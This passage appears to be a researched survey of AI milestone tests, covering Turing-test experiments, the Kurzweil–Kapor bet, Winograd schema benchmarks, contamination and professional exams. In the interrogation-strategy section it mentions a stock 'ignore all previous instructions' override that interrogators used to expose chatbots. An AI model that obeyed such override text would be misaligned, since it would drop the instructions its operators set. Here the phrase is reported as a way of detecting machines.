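Jones and Bergen ran a third study to find out whether having more than five minutes would help interrogators. They recruited another 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes. Conversations were nearly three times as long as before, typically 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, only marginally above chance after statistical correction. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

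Ten more minutes did not let people reliably identify the machine, though the extra time may have helped a little. Among online participants, LLaMa's win rate was nine points lower in the long games than in the short ones, and ELIZA's was about eleven points lower, but each drop is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5's result was well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had achieved with the same kind of participant, but the model and the time limit both changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

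### Turing's 70% figure

Turing forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met the forecast even without the persona, since its win rate of 36% means that interrogators were right 64% of the time. LLaMa met it too. ELIZA did not, because interrogators were right about it 77% of the time.

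Without the persona, the margin is small. GPT-4.5's figure comes from 141 games, so it is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and the students alone were right 72% of the time. With the persona, the result is clear, because interrogators were right only 27% of the time. Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early. He also underestimated the storage needed, at least with present methods. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which would fill about 400 times the 10^9 binary digits he allowed even if each took up only one digit.

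Goostman, however, also met the forecast by fooling 33% of its judges, even though the other 67% were right. This is the best reason for agreeing with critics such as Temtsin and colleagues that Turing's figure was a forecast, not a pass mark. A pass mark has to come from the purpose of the game, which is to find out whether an interrogator can tell the machine from a person, and an interrogator who is right 70% of the time can usually do so. If 30% were the pass mark, ELIZA would have come within three points of passing among the online participants.

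### A stricter game

The most serious challenge to the view that language models pass the Turing test comes from Temtsin and colleagues, who tried to follow Turing's instructions closely. Their game was more demanding than the one in San Diego because they set no time limit and also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman, as a benchmark for the game in which a computer imitates a human. They ran 37 trials of each game, and all but one of the interrogators identified the machine when it played.

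Turing's standard was the interrogators' error rate in the man-and-woman game, whereas Jones and Bergen's was 50%. Suppose that men are poor at imitating women and fool the interrogator only 30% of the time. A machine with a 30% win rate would then pass by Turing's standard but fail by Jones and Bergen's. If men fool the interrogator half the time, the two standards agree. Turing's pass mark therefore depends on the interrogators' skill, and an experimenter cannot know beforehand whether it will make the test easier or harder than a 50% mark would.

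GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, fooled only one of 37 interrogators, so the choice of benchmark hardly affects the conclusion. Even allowing for the small sample, its true win rate was probably no higher than about 14%, which is lower than ELIZA's in San Diego. The paper's latest version dates from August 2026, but its experiment did not test GPT-4.5 or any newer model. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that in earlier three-party tests of older models, interrogators caught the machine more than 90% of the time.

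The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they differed in the model, its instructions and the time allowed. The instructions could account for much of the gap, since the persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Unlimited time could also account for some of it. Interrogators with no time limit can continue until they are satisfied, whereas Jones and Bergen's had to give a verdict after five or fifteen minutes, whether or not they felt ready.

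### Other languages, groups and speech

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a test in Finnish in May 2026. Most of the other experiments were in English, as is most of the text that models learn from, so a smaller language might be harder for them. The judges sent written questions to another participant and to an OpenAI model, guessed after each pair of answers which came from the person, and gave a final verdict after at least three rounds. Only 36 people completed the experiment, so the earlier warning about small samples applies more strongly here.

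Results are more mixed in group conversations. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes timed discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which every participant was both a contestant and a judge. People sometimes took the models for humans, but the paper concludes that human contributions could still be recognised, with some mistakes.

Speech was still much harder for the systems that *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested. Listeners judged real English speakers to be human 87% of the time and the best machine 38%. For Chinese, the figures were 70% and 37%. Many of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Turing deliberately kept voices out of the game, so a failure in speech does not invalidate a pass in text, but it limits what that pass shows about whether a machine could replace a person on the telephone.

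### What the interrogators asked

Dennett's argument that a short conversation can reveal general intelligence depends on the interrogator asking difficult questions about a wide range of subjects. Jones and Bergen sorted their games by the interrogators' strategies, and a game could count under more than one. Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, experiences or humour in half. In about 19%, they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, including games with questions about current events.

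Turing had imagined an interrogator asking for a sonnet, a sum and the solution to a chess problem. These conversations had only about four messages from each side, which left little room for such requests, and most people did not try them. The conversations are therefore too narrow a sample to support Dennett's inference.

Interrogators were most often right when they said something very odd, such as nonsense words, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did either. The tricks themselves may not explain the better results, because the people who thought of them may simply have been better interrogators. French had recommended questions about invented words for rather different reasons, and the result is at least encouraging for his approach.

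Kapor's prediction fared worse. He had expected a smart judge to expose the machine by asking about human experience, but such questions were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models learned from it.

The students did better than the online participants against every machine. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online participants relied more on emotional questions and on trying to get the witness to say something taboo. But the choice of question explains only part of the gap, since the students were more accurate with all but one strategy. They could also use what they had in common with the human witness, such as campus lunch spots and the latest slang. Even so, when GPT-4.5 had its persona,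 they judged it to be the human, rather than their fellow student, 69% of the time.

Participants' age, knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots did not consistently predict their accuracy. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, reward correct verdicts or give feedback between rounds, so their results do not rule out that some people can spot the machine. People who had practised or had money at stake might do considerably better.

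### Why ignorance looked human

The most common reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, at 27%, concerned style, such as a typing error or a turn of phrase that seemed human. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as one witness repeatedly dodging questions. Many had only a gut feeling. Interrogators mentioned intelligence in the usual sense much less often.

When knowledge did come up, it often counted against the witness. A witness's failure to know something was among the types of reason most often associated with a correct verdict. One interrogator explained that any AI should have known it. In 1950 a correct answer to a hard sum might have suggested a person, but by 2025 people knew that computers are good at sums and facts, so a fast, complete and correct answer was suspicious. Turing partly foresaw this, since his imaginary witness gets its addition wrong.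 He could not easily have foreseen how much a machine would have to conceal. A language model can say something sensible about most subjects, and it has to leave out nearly all of that to pass for a particular introverted nineteen-year-old.

ELIZA benefited from the same expectations. Some people judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be polite, like the assistants they knew.

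Jones and Bergen conclude that the game may test humanlikeness more than intelligence. A win shows that the witness fit the interrogator's idea of a person, or didn't fit their idea of a machine. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the mistakes a human would, rather than by displaying knowledge.

Two comparisons in the results strongly support this reading. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although ELIZA only matches patterns in what the user types and GPT-4o can explain a contract or write a working program. The test therefore did not rank the two by intelligence. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its instructions changed, although the model, and therefore its general ability, was the same in both conditions.

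Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt does not invalidate the pass, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the same manner into a model instead. They are right about the pass, but this does not fully settle the matter, because the shorter instructions had already told the model its goal. A skilled deceiver told to pass for a student will work out unaided that students don't write in tidy paragraphs. GPT-4.5 could play the part but did not reliably choose it. Bergen suggests much the same when he distinguishes the ability to appear human from the ability to work out what that would take.

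The other reply is that the models cannot have won by slang and typing errors alone, because in the three-party game a machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time just to match them. A program that could not follow the conversation would fall short of that, as ELIZA did. But the real people had only about four messages to show what they were like, mostly in answer to questions about their day, so a machine that matched them had matched only a small part of what people can do.

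Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the human witness 73% of the time, so someone who knew this could pick whichever witness seemed *less* human and be right 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, then, the machine can be distinguished from a person. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so interrogators might well favour one of two human witnesses over the other. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. Their answer is reasonable, and it also means that the result depends on what people currently expect of machines and of one another. The same model might do worse in a few years, once interrogators have learned to treat slang as a sign of a machine.

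Researchers disagree about whether to keep the test. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises an article published in *Science* that August, which argues against treating imitation of humans as the measure of AI. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for keeping the test and making it harder, because a well-designed version would demand human-level intelligence across many tasks. One of the main improvements it proposes is to have the interrogator chat with both parties at once. Jones and Bergen's game already had this feature and the machines passed, so a harder test will need other changes too.

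### The test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil and Kapor had agreed on a much harder test, with rules set out in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three appoints three judges and three human contestants. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat on the committee, Kapor or his nominee has another, and the third goes to somebody with a position between theirs. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by typed messages for two hours each, so the computer faces six hours of questions. Every contestant may invent a life story.

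The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- Each judge also ranks the four contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked contestant a machine, the second condition, on ranking, is stricter than the first, on the verdict. A computer that two judges ranked last would fail both. Its median rank would be 1, and no person could have a median that low, because only one judge would be left to rank a person last. But a computer could convince all three judges that it was human and still fail on ranking, if they all put it third of the four. Ranking is also partly luck. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would finish in the top two about half the time, and somewhat more often once ties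 count in its favour, so it might well fail a single trial.

Kurzweil has some protection against bad luck because the test can be run more than once. He or any committee member may call a session before 2029 if they find the money for it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can also call one, but it does not have to hold more than two before the final session in 2029. Each session has at least three trials, though the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

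The main difference from the San Diego experiment is time. Two hours is 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's short games and eight times as long as their long ones, so a judge has time to return to an earlier answer, teach the contestant a new game or ask for the sonnet. The judges need not be experts, but a committee that includes Kapor or his nominee is unlikely to choose people who would spend the two hours on small talk. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding, so their results cannot settle the bet.

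The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor, 2002, *Bet 1*). The bet runs until the end of 2029 and has no declared winner. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that, after Goostman, Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. Ten years later, when Science Friday interviewed him about his 2024 book, he still spoke of the test as something to come. He kept to his 2029 prediction but thought a computer would probably pass sooner.

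Other forecasters mostly expect him to win. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the terms of the bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. By October 2025, they gave a machine an 85% chance of passing in time. On a separate question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), Metaculus users estimated May 2029. Forecasters who could already read that GPT-4.5 had beaten real people in five-minute tests still thought a machine would need several more years to pass a long test with an informed questioner.

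## Commonsense reasoning: the pronoun tests

Interrogators in the conversation experiments judged witnesses largely by their style, so a machine could win while showing little knowledge. Style doesn't affect the score in Levesque's pronoun test, where the machine only chooses between two answers. Language models scored about 90% on it in 2019, roughly five years before one beat real people in the three-party Turing test. Two people who had set up the challenge later agreed that machines had overcome it, but denied that the machines had common sense.

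### Why grammar does not settle the pronoun

Suppose a program that knows nothing about objects has to work out what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." It might try any of these clues:

- Grammar. "It" can stand for any single thing, and the trophy and the suitcase are both single things.
- Word order. The program could always pick the nearer noun (the suitcase) or always pick the subject of the sentence (the trophy). Neither rule changes its answer when "big" becomes "small", so each is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other.
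- What the adjective can describe. If some women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, "they" must be the women, since pills can't be pregnant. But trophies and suitcases can both be big.
- Word association. "Fast" turns up near "racecar" more often than near "school bus", so Levesque and colleagues rejected a schema in which a racecar zooms past a school bus and put a delivery truck in its place.

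People instead use their knowledge that a thing doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small.

The word that changes between the two sentences is the schema's special word. A contestant sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any rule that ignores the special word will be right half the time on average. But a program can still exploit the special word. If "too small" follows "suitcase" more often than it follows "trophy" in ordinary writing, a program can use that fact without knowing what a suitcase is. Levesque and colleagues called this possibility "wildly implausible" for Winograd's sentence about the councillors and the demonstrators.

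### What a high score was meant to show

*Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences* (Isaak and Michael) starts from Levesque's claim that a machine that passes the test is probably thinking as people do. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) finds two expectations in the original proposal. A system that solved the schemas would have a reasonable amount of commonsense knowledge and be able to reason with it, and it could also act intelligently in roughly Turing's sense.

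Levesque and colleagues preferred their test to Turing's because it left no room for evasion and was easier to run. A non-expert could mark the answers, and a person would need about 25 minutes to answer fifty questions. They conceded that their test was less demanding than the conversation about sonnets that Turing imagined.

People can read the distorted digits that websites use to keep out automated programs, and in 2012 computers mostly could not. Levesque and colleagues thought that a program might one day read them perfectly, but that the task was too limited to support any general conclusion. The same objection applies to their own pronoun test. Hofstadter, who had once expected a chess champion program to ask to talk about poetry, warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence and leave the problem of understanding untouched.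 Ed Hovy, another researcher, told Morgenstern two months later that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, later built one of the first programs to do much better than chance.

### The 2016 contest and a two-year prediction

Levesque and colleagues thought that the winning program would probably work from facts about space, time and people that somebody had written in a formal language. They were open to statistical methods but felt that using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test. The approach they favoured did badly, and getting the right knowledge was evidently harder than reasoning with it. Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software did the preparation.

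The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems taken from published writing. The best scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the examples already published and did no better than chance on new ones. Levesque and colleagues awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round, which would have used the schemas themselves.

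Some experts expected progress to stay slow. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, rather tentatively. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, saying that recent scores were around 50 or 60% and that no technique would raise them to 80 or 90% in two years.

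This prediction was correct, but only narrowly. Yudkowsky wrote that it had a year left, so it expired some time in 2018, when the best published score on the standard set of 273 questions was 63.7%. By the end of 2019, the best score was 90.1%.

Yudkowsky was more interested in the panellists' silence. They had been confident about what machines would not do for decades, but struggled to name anything machines would not do in two years. He also argued that the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. If he is right, passing a milestone is usually weaker evidence of general intelligence than people expected when they set it.

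### Choosing the likelier sentence

Trinh and Le (2018) scored 63.7% in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and using language models to estimate which of the two completed sentences was more probable. A language model gives a probability to each successive word, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sentence.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Both completed sentences open with "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because", so the table omits that part, which cancels out.

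| Rest of the sentence | Probability of the noun | Probability of the ending, given the noun | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy / is too big | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.00012 |
| the suitcase / is too big | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.00016 |
| the trophy / is too small | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| the suitcase / is too small | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.00040 |

If the program compares the products, it picks the suitcase both times and gets the first question wrong, because this imaginary model gives "the suitcase" a higher probability at that point, whatever comes next. If the program compares only the endings, it gets both questions right, because "too big" is three times as likely after "the trophy" as after "the suitcase", and "too small" is five times as likely after "the suitcase" as after "the trophy". Trinh and Le tried both methods and found that comparing the endings generally worked better.

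Trinh and Le's final system combined 14 language models. The best earlier system had scored 52.8%, barely above guessing. Some of the improvement came from training on about a million web documents that Trinh and Le had selected because they shared phrases with the test questions, though not because they contained the answers.

Trinh and Le also checked which words had most influenced the program's choices. In 97 of 133 questions, the special word was among the two that most favoured the correct answer, which they took as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". Walid S. replied in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018) that methods that learn from data cannot be serious models of the reasoning that language requires. Neither conclusion follows from a score of 63.7%. A program with common sense would rely on the special word, but so would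 a program that had only learned which words go together.

Later systems also used language models, but fine-tuned them by giving them extra training on similar pronoun questions. Google's BERT reached 72.5% this way in May 2019, and Facebook's RoBERTa reached 90.1% in November. GPT-3 then scored 88.3% in 2020 without fine-tuning, so high scores did not depend on extra training on this kind of question.

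### WinoGrande, the enlarged set

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported RoBERTa's 90.1% in *WinoGrande*, a paper whose main purpose was to question such scores. They suspected that models were solving the schemas for the wrong reasons. Earlier researchers had found that about 13.5% of the original questions could be answered by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. But these questions cannot explain a score of 90%, because a program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

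Sakaguchi and colleagues were looking for subtler giveaways, which nobody would notice in a single question but which a model could learn from thousands. They built a much larger set in these steps:

1. Paid online workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs. Other workers checked them, and about 53,000 survived.
2. RoBERTa, after a little training on 6,000 of these, converted each of the others into a list of numbers representing its text.
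3. Sixty-four very simple programs each studied a random part of the questions, using only those numbers, and predicted the answers to the rest.
4. If at least three-quarters of the predictions for a question were right, it became a candidate for removal. The filter removed up to 500 of the most predictable questions at a time and then repeated the process.

The filter left 12,282 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues released most of the rejected ones as training material, bringing the total to about 44,000. One rejected pair concerns a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting (or, in the other version, dull). A program can answer both versions by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey liked.

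People scored 94% on the filtered questions. The best model scored 79.1% when trained on all the available material and 59.4% when trained on only the smallest portion. The gap soon closed, as the table shows. Kocijan and colleagues collected most of these scores, and *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4's.

| System | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's 14 models, 2018 | 63.7% | – |
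| GPT-2, 2019 | 70.7% | – |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned, 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Google's T5, fine-tuned, 2021 | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-4, shown a few examples, 2023 | – | 87.5% |
| People | 92.1% (on 143 questions) | 94% |

WinoGrande gained size but lost some quality. The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions were left without a partner, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. On those questions, a rule that ignores the special word can be right more than half the time. Some of the sentences are also poor. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", but the sentence has already said that the tablecloths are square.

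Kocijan and colleagues conclude that models soon reached human level on WinoGrande, and that their scores reflected little progress in commonsense reasoning. Even so, one of Metaculus's definitions of AGI requires a high score on the original Winograd schemas.

### The verdict of two founders

Davis and Morgenstern had helped to write the 2012 proposal and run the 2016 contest. With Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and Marcus, they conceded that machines had largely overcome the challenge as first formulated, and that both expectations behind it were false. The test was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but it was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. In their view, the basic mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to do the same.

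They did not accept that language models could reason with common sense consistently well, and they gave several reasons:

- The schemas cover too little. Hardly any concern what one person thinks another believes, and none deals with ethical choices. Every pronoun refers to something the text has named, whereas people also say things like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home."
- A model fine-tuned on pronoun questions may be unable to use what it has learned anywhere else. It might handle "too big" correctly in a schema and still be no help in packing a suitcase.
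- Models that chose the right answer were often unable to recognise the right explanation for it.
- Language models gave nonsensical or plainly wrong answers to other questions.

The point about coverage is sound however well later models score, because it concerns the questions and not the models. But Kocijan and colleagues also thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that the same models would solve schemas on subjects missing from the collection. Their worry about fine-tuned models applies less to GPT-3 and its successors, which did well without fine-tuning. The last two reasons rest on what models could do in about 2020 to 2022, so they need fresh evidence.

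Their first lesson for other researchers was to be careful with proxies, tests that stand in for the ability people care about. They doubted that any set of short questions of a single type could test common sense, because someone can always train a model on similar questions. They suggested larger tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. These tasks are harder to mark, and easy marking was one of the main attractions of the schemas.

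### Memory, shortcuts and new questions

A model might also do well because its training data contained the test, which researchers call contamination. Suppose an article explains that the suitcase is too small. A model trained on that article will give the words "the suitcase is too small" a higher probability. Comparing the probabilities of the two completed sentences then produces the right answer, even if the model would fail on a new sentence about a violin and a drawer.

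Levesque and colleagues wrote that access to a large body of text would probably not help a program, assuming that nobody had posted the answers on the web. The same paper included more than thirty schemas with their answers, and the trophy sentence has since appeared in hundreds of articles. Gevers and colleagues cite findings that two public collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, contain 58.2% and around 30% of the original schemas, respectively. The estimates for WinoGrande's published validation questions are only about 1 or 2%.

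To test how much the exact wording matters, Gevers and colleagues rewrote the WinoGrande validation questions so that the blank came at the end. All ten models in their main comparison did worse. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. On a sample of 100 original schemas it fell further, from 88% to 66%, as one would expect if the model had memorised some of them.

Memorization does not seem to explain the drop on WinoGrande. The training data for the earlier LLaMA models included 22 of the validation questions, and the models did not do significantly better on those, although with so few questions only a large difference would have been detectable. Most models also did worse on rewritten questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public.

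Gevers and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may be responsible instead. For the original questions, they compared the probabilities of the words after the blank, but for the rewritten ones they had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves, which depend partly on how common each word is. In the invented example above, that kind of preference produced the wrong answer. Gevers and colleagues consider the new measure more accurate, but neither measure shows how a model would reply if asked the question directly. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

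The strongest evidence that models were not relying on memorised answers comes from the test portion of a benchmark called WNLI, which has about 145 questions from a previously unreleased collection of schemas. According to Kocijan and colleagues, fine-tuned models scored between about 75% and 89% on these questions in 2019, while people scored 96%. The models cannot have memorised the answers from the web, though they may have learned habits of the people who write schemas. GPT-4's 87.5% on WinoGrande is further evidence against memorisation, because OpenAI found contamination in only about 0.9% of a sample of the questions and GPT-4 was given just a few worked examples.

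By 2023 at the latest, language models could resolve pronouns well, even in sentences they had not been trained on. This is much weaker than what Levesque claimed, since a model could have this skill and lack common sense about other things.

### Where common sense still fails

Suppose somebody has to return a rental car to an office across the road and asks whether to walk or drive. People see at once that the car has to go too, but many language models have advised walking. *BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 questions of this sort, covering 20 kinds of trap. In another of the questions, the user's internet connection is down and the model has to say whether to google the problem or phone the provider.

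Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3%, when it could reason at length before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without such reasoning, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest. Models averaged 40% on them, and GPT-4o got them all wrong. Extra reasoning added only about three points overall and lowered scores on some kinds of question. Models did best on questions about exponential growth, at 95%. Tang suspects that their training data included many classic puzzles of that kind, which would be a mild form of contamination.

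The trophy and car questions are both about where objects are and what follows from that. A model can handle the first and fail the second because the likeliest continuation is usually the right answer to a schema. Things that don't fit usually are too big for their containers. But when somebody asks whether to walk or drive across a street, walking is nearly always the sensible advice, and the model has to account for the one detail that makes it wrong. According to Tang, the models have the relevant knowledge, that a car must be present for someone to return it, but fail to apply it.

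These scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Tang built the questions around known weaknesses. Tang also had no formal human baseline. This matters most for the three questions that every model got wrong on every attempt, because without human answers it is hard to tell whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are badly written.

The models were also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer on every attempt for only 74% of the questions. The paper describes ten attempts per question, but its total of 300 answers per model implies three attempts. If there were only three, ten would probably have revealed more mistakes.

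GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o, so mistakes of this kind were becoming rarer by early 2026. Both companies have since released newer models, which Tang's study could not include.

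## Professional examinations

Professional examinations test what people find hard, such as the exceptions to a rule of evidence or the most likely cause of a fever, and leave out questions like Tang's about returning a rental car, which every candidate would get right. Language models became good at examination questions early. GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar examination in March 2023, and models reached the pass mark on US medical licensing questions at about the same time. This was two years before a model beat real people in the three-party Turing test. Yet in a later trial, members of the public who consulted such models about medical problems did no better than people who looked for help elsewhere.

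### Who proposed examinations, and what they expected

Allen Newell, one of the three researchers who had linked chess to the core of human intellect, suggested in 1973 that someone build a single program able to take a standard intelligence test. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) turned a similar idea into a research programme called psychometric AI. In *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, Bringsjord (2011) first defined intelligence as doing extremely well on every intelligence test that psychologists have established and validated. He then added tests of mechanical ability and of artistic and literary creativity. On this view, passing all the tests is a sufficient milestone, but passing only one proves little.

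Fischler and Firschein had objected in 1987 that a machine would need special preparation for each task in an IQ test, since nobody could describe a new task to it in ordinary conversation. Bringsjord replied that broad tests already cover this. In one part of the Wechsler test, for example, the examiner might ask why manufacturers make car tyres from rubber and not plastic. The objection has since lost most of its force, because a user can describe a new task to a language model in plain words.

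In a 2005 paper, which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. His sample of jobs includes paralegal, financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those jobs.

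According to *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Nilsson later relaxed the condition and asked only that machines be able to automate the jobs. MIRI preferred his test to the alternatives and suggested making it precise by giving machines a vocational examination for each important job. This brings back a difficulty that Nilsson had avoided, because an examination is only a proxy for a job. MIRI's example, the American commercial driver's licence, does test part of the job, since candidates have to drive. The closest the bar examination comes to this is two exercises in drafting a document from a supplied file.

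Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, proposed the "robot college student" test in 2012. A robot passes if it can enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get its degree. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) still regarded graduation as a relatively straightforward measure of human-level AI, but thought partial progress was much harder to measure. Axios' *This robot went to college* reports that a robot named Bina48 has completed a 16-week course on the philosophy of love at a Californian university. Its teacher had worked with its developers to prepare it, and one course is much less than a degree, which takes years of deadlines, seminars and changes of subject.

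Clark and Etzioni (2016), of the Allen Institute for AI, made the most practical case for examinations in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?* They argued that school tests are easy to mark, come in many levels of difficulty and allow a direct comparison with people. They also thought the variety of questions would prevent a program from succeeding with a single trick, which they saw as a danger with Winograd schemas. They wrote that a computer that passed would "not necessarily" be intelligent, though it would have several skills that we associate with intelligence. They wanted examinations to be one part of a larger set of tests.

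At the time, their own program, Aristo, correctly answered 75% of fourth-grade, 63% of eighth-grade and 41% of twelfth-grade science questions, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. No program came close to passing a complete science exam for nine-year-olds. In 2019, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* reported that Aristo had earned an A on the eighth-grade multiple-choice questions, but repeated that such exams are not a full test of machine intelligence. In 2023, GPT-4 passed a bar exam.

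None of these writers held that passing one professional examination would prove general intelligence. Bringsjord required a machine to pass every validated test, Nilsson required it to do the jobs themselves, and Goertzel required it to complete a whole degree. Step 2 of the argument from test to upheaval therefore had little support among these writers when the test was a professional examination.

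### What any fool knows

Ernest Davis, who had helped write the Winograd proposal, warned in advance that a pass would mean little. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), he argued that examiners write tests around what people find difficult. A person who has mastered the difficult parts of a subject has nearly always mastered the rest, but a machine may not have, because what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

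In particular, tests leave out what "any fool knows". For example, you can't fit a whole watermelon into a sandwich bag, even by folding it, but you could cut off a piece that fits. Davis thought it easy to imagine a program that could manipulate the equations of general relativity with no idea how the ordinary world works. He judged that only eight of the 75 questions on a practice SAT physics test drew on real-world knowledge, most of them very slightly.

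He also found a question in a New York test for fourth-graders that rewards a lack of understanding. The question gives the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asks for the temperature on the fifth. The intended answer is 54. A program can get this right by continuing the number sequence, but it would need to know something about weather to see that the question is nonsense.

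Clark and Etzioni answered that examinations test common sense indirectly. In one example, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical plant in a dark room, and the candidate has to say what the experiment is about. To reason it out, the candidate must know that a plant near a sunny window gets light and that a dark room has none. They were right that this knowledge helps, but no program in 2016 did well enough to show whether a program needs it.

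Both sides were partly right. Davis expected that passing would almost certainly take major advances in how programs represent and reason with knowledge, and that statistics about the surface of the text would not be enough. Clark and Etzioni allowed that methods based on data might suffice, which they said would be a startling result. Language models, which learn from data, did pass. But Davis's main warning was sound. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after GPT-4 passed the bar examination, gave wrong answers to all of Tang's questions like the one about the rental car.

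### GPT-4 takes the bar examination

The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use, lasts twelve hours over two days. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions for half the marks, and write six essays and complete two drafting exercises for the other half. The maximum score is 400, and most states that use the examination set the pass mark at 270.

OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam result when it launched the model, and Katz, Bommarito and colleagues published the details in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). Some of them had already tested an earlier model on the multiple-choice part and predicted a pass within 18 months. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the average student, 49.2% for ChatGPT and 25% for random guessing. Its best subject was contracts, at 88.1%, and its worst was civil procedure, at 61.1%, which was also the students'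 worst. Graders gave its written answers an average of 4.2 out of 6, and its total score was about 297. OpenAI found none of the questions in the model's training data.

GPT-4 finished the bar exam in six minutes, according to Alexander (2024) in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

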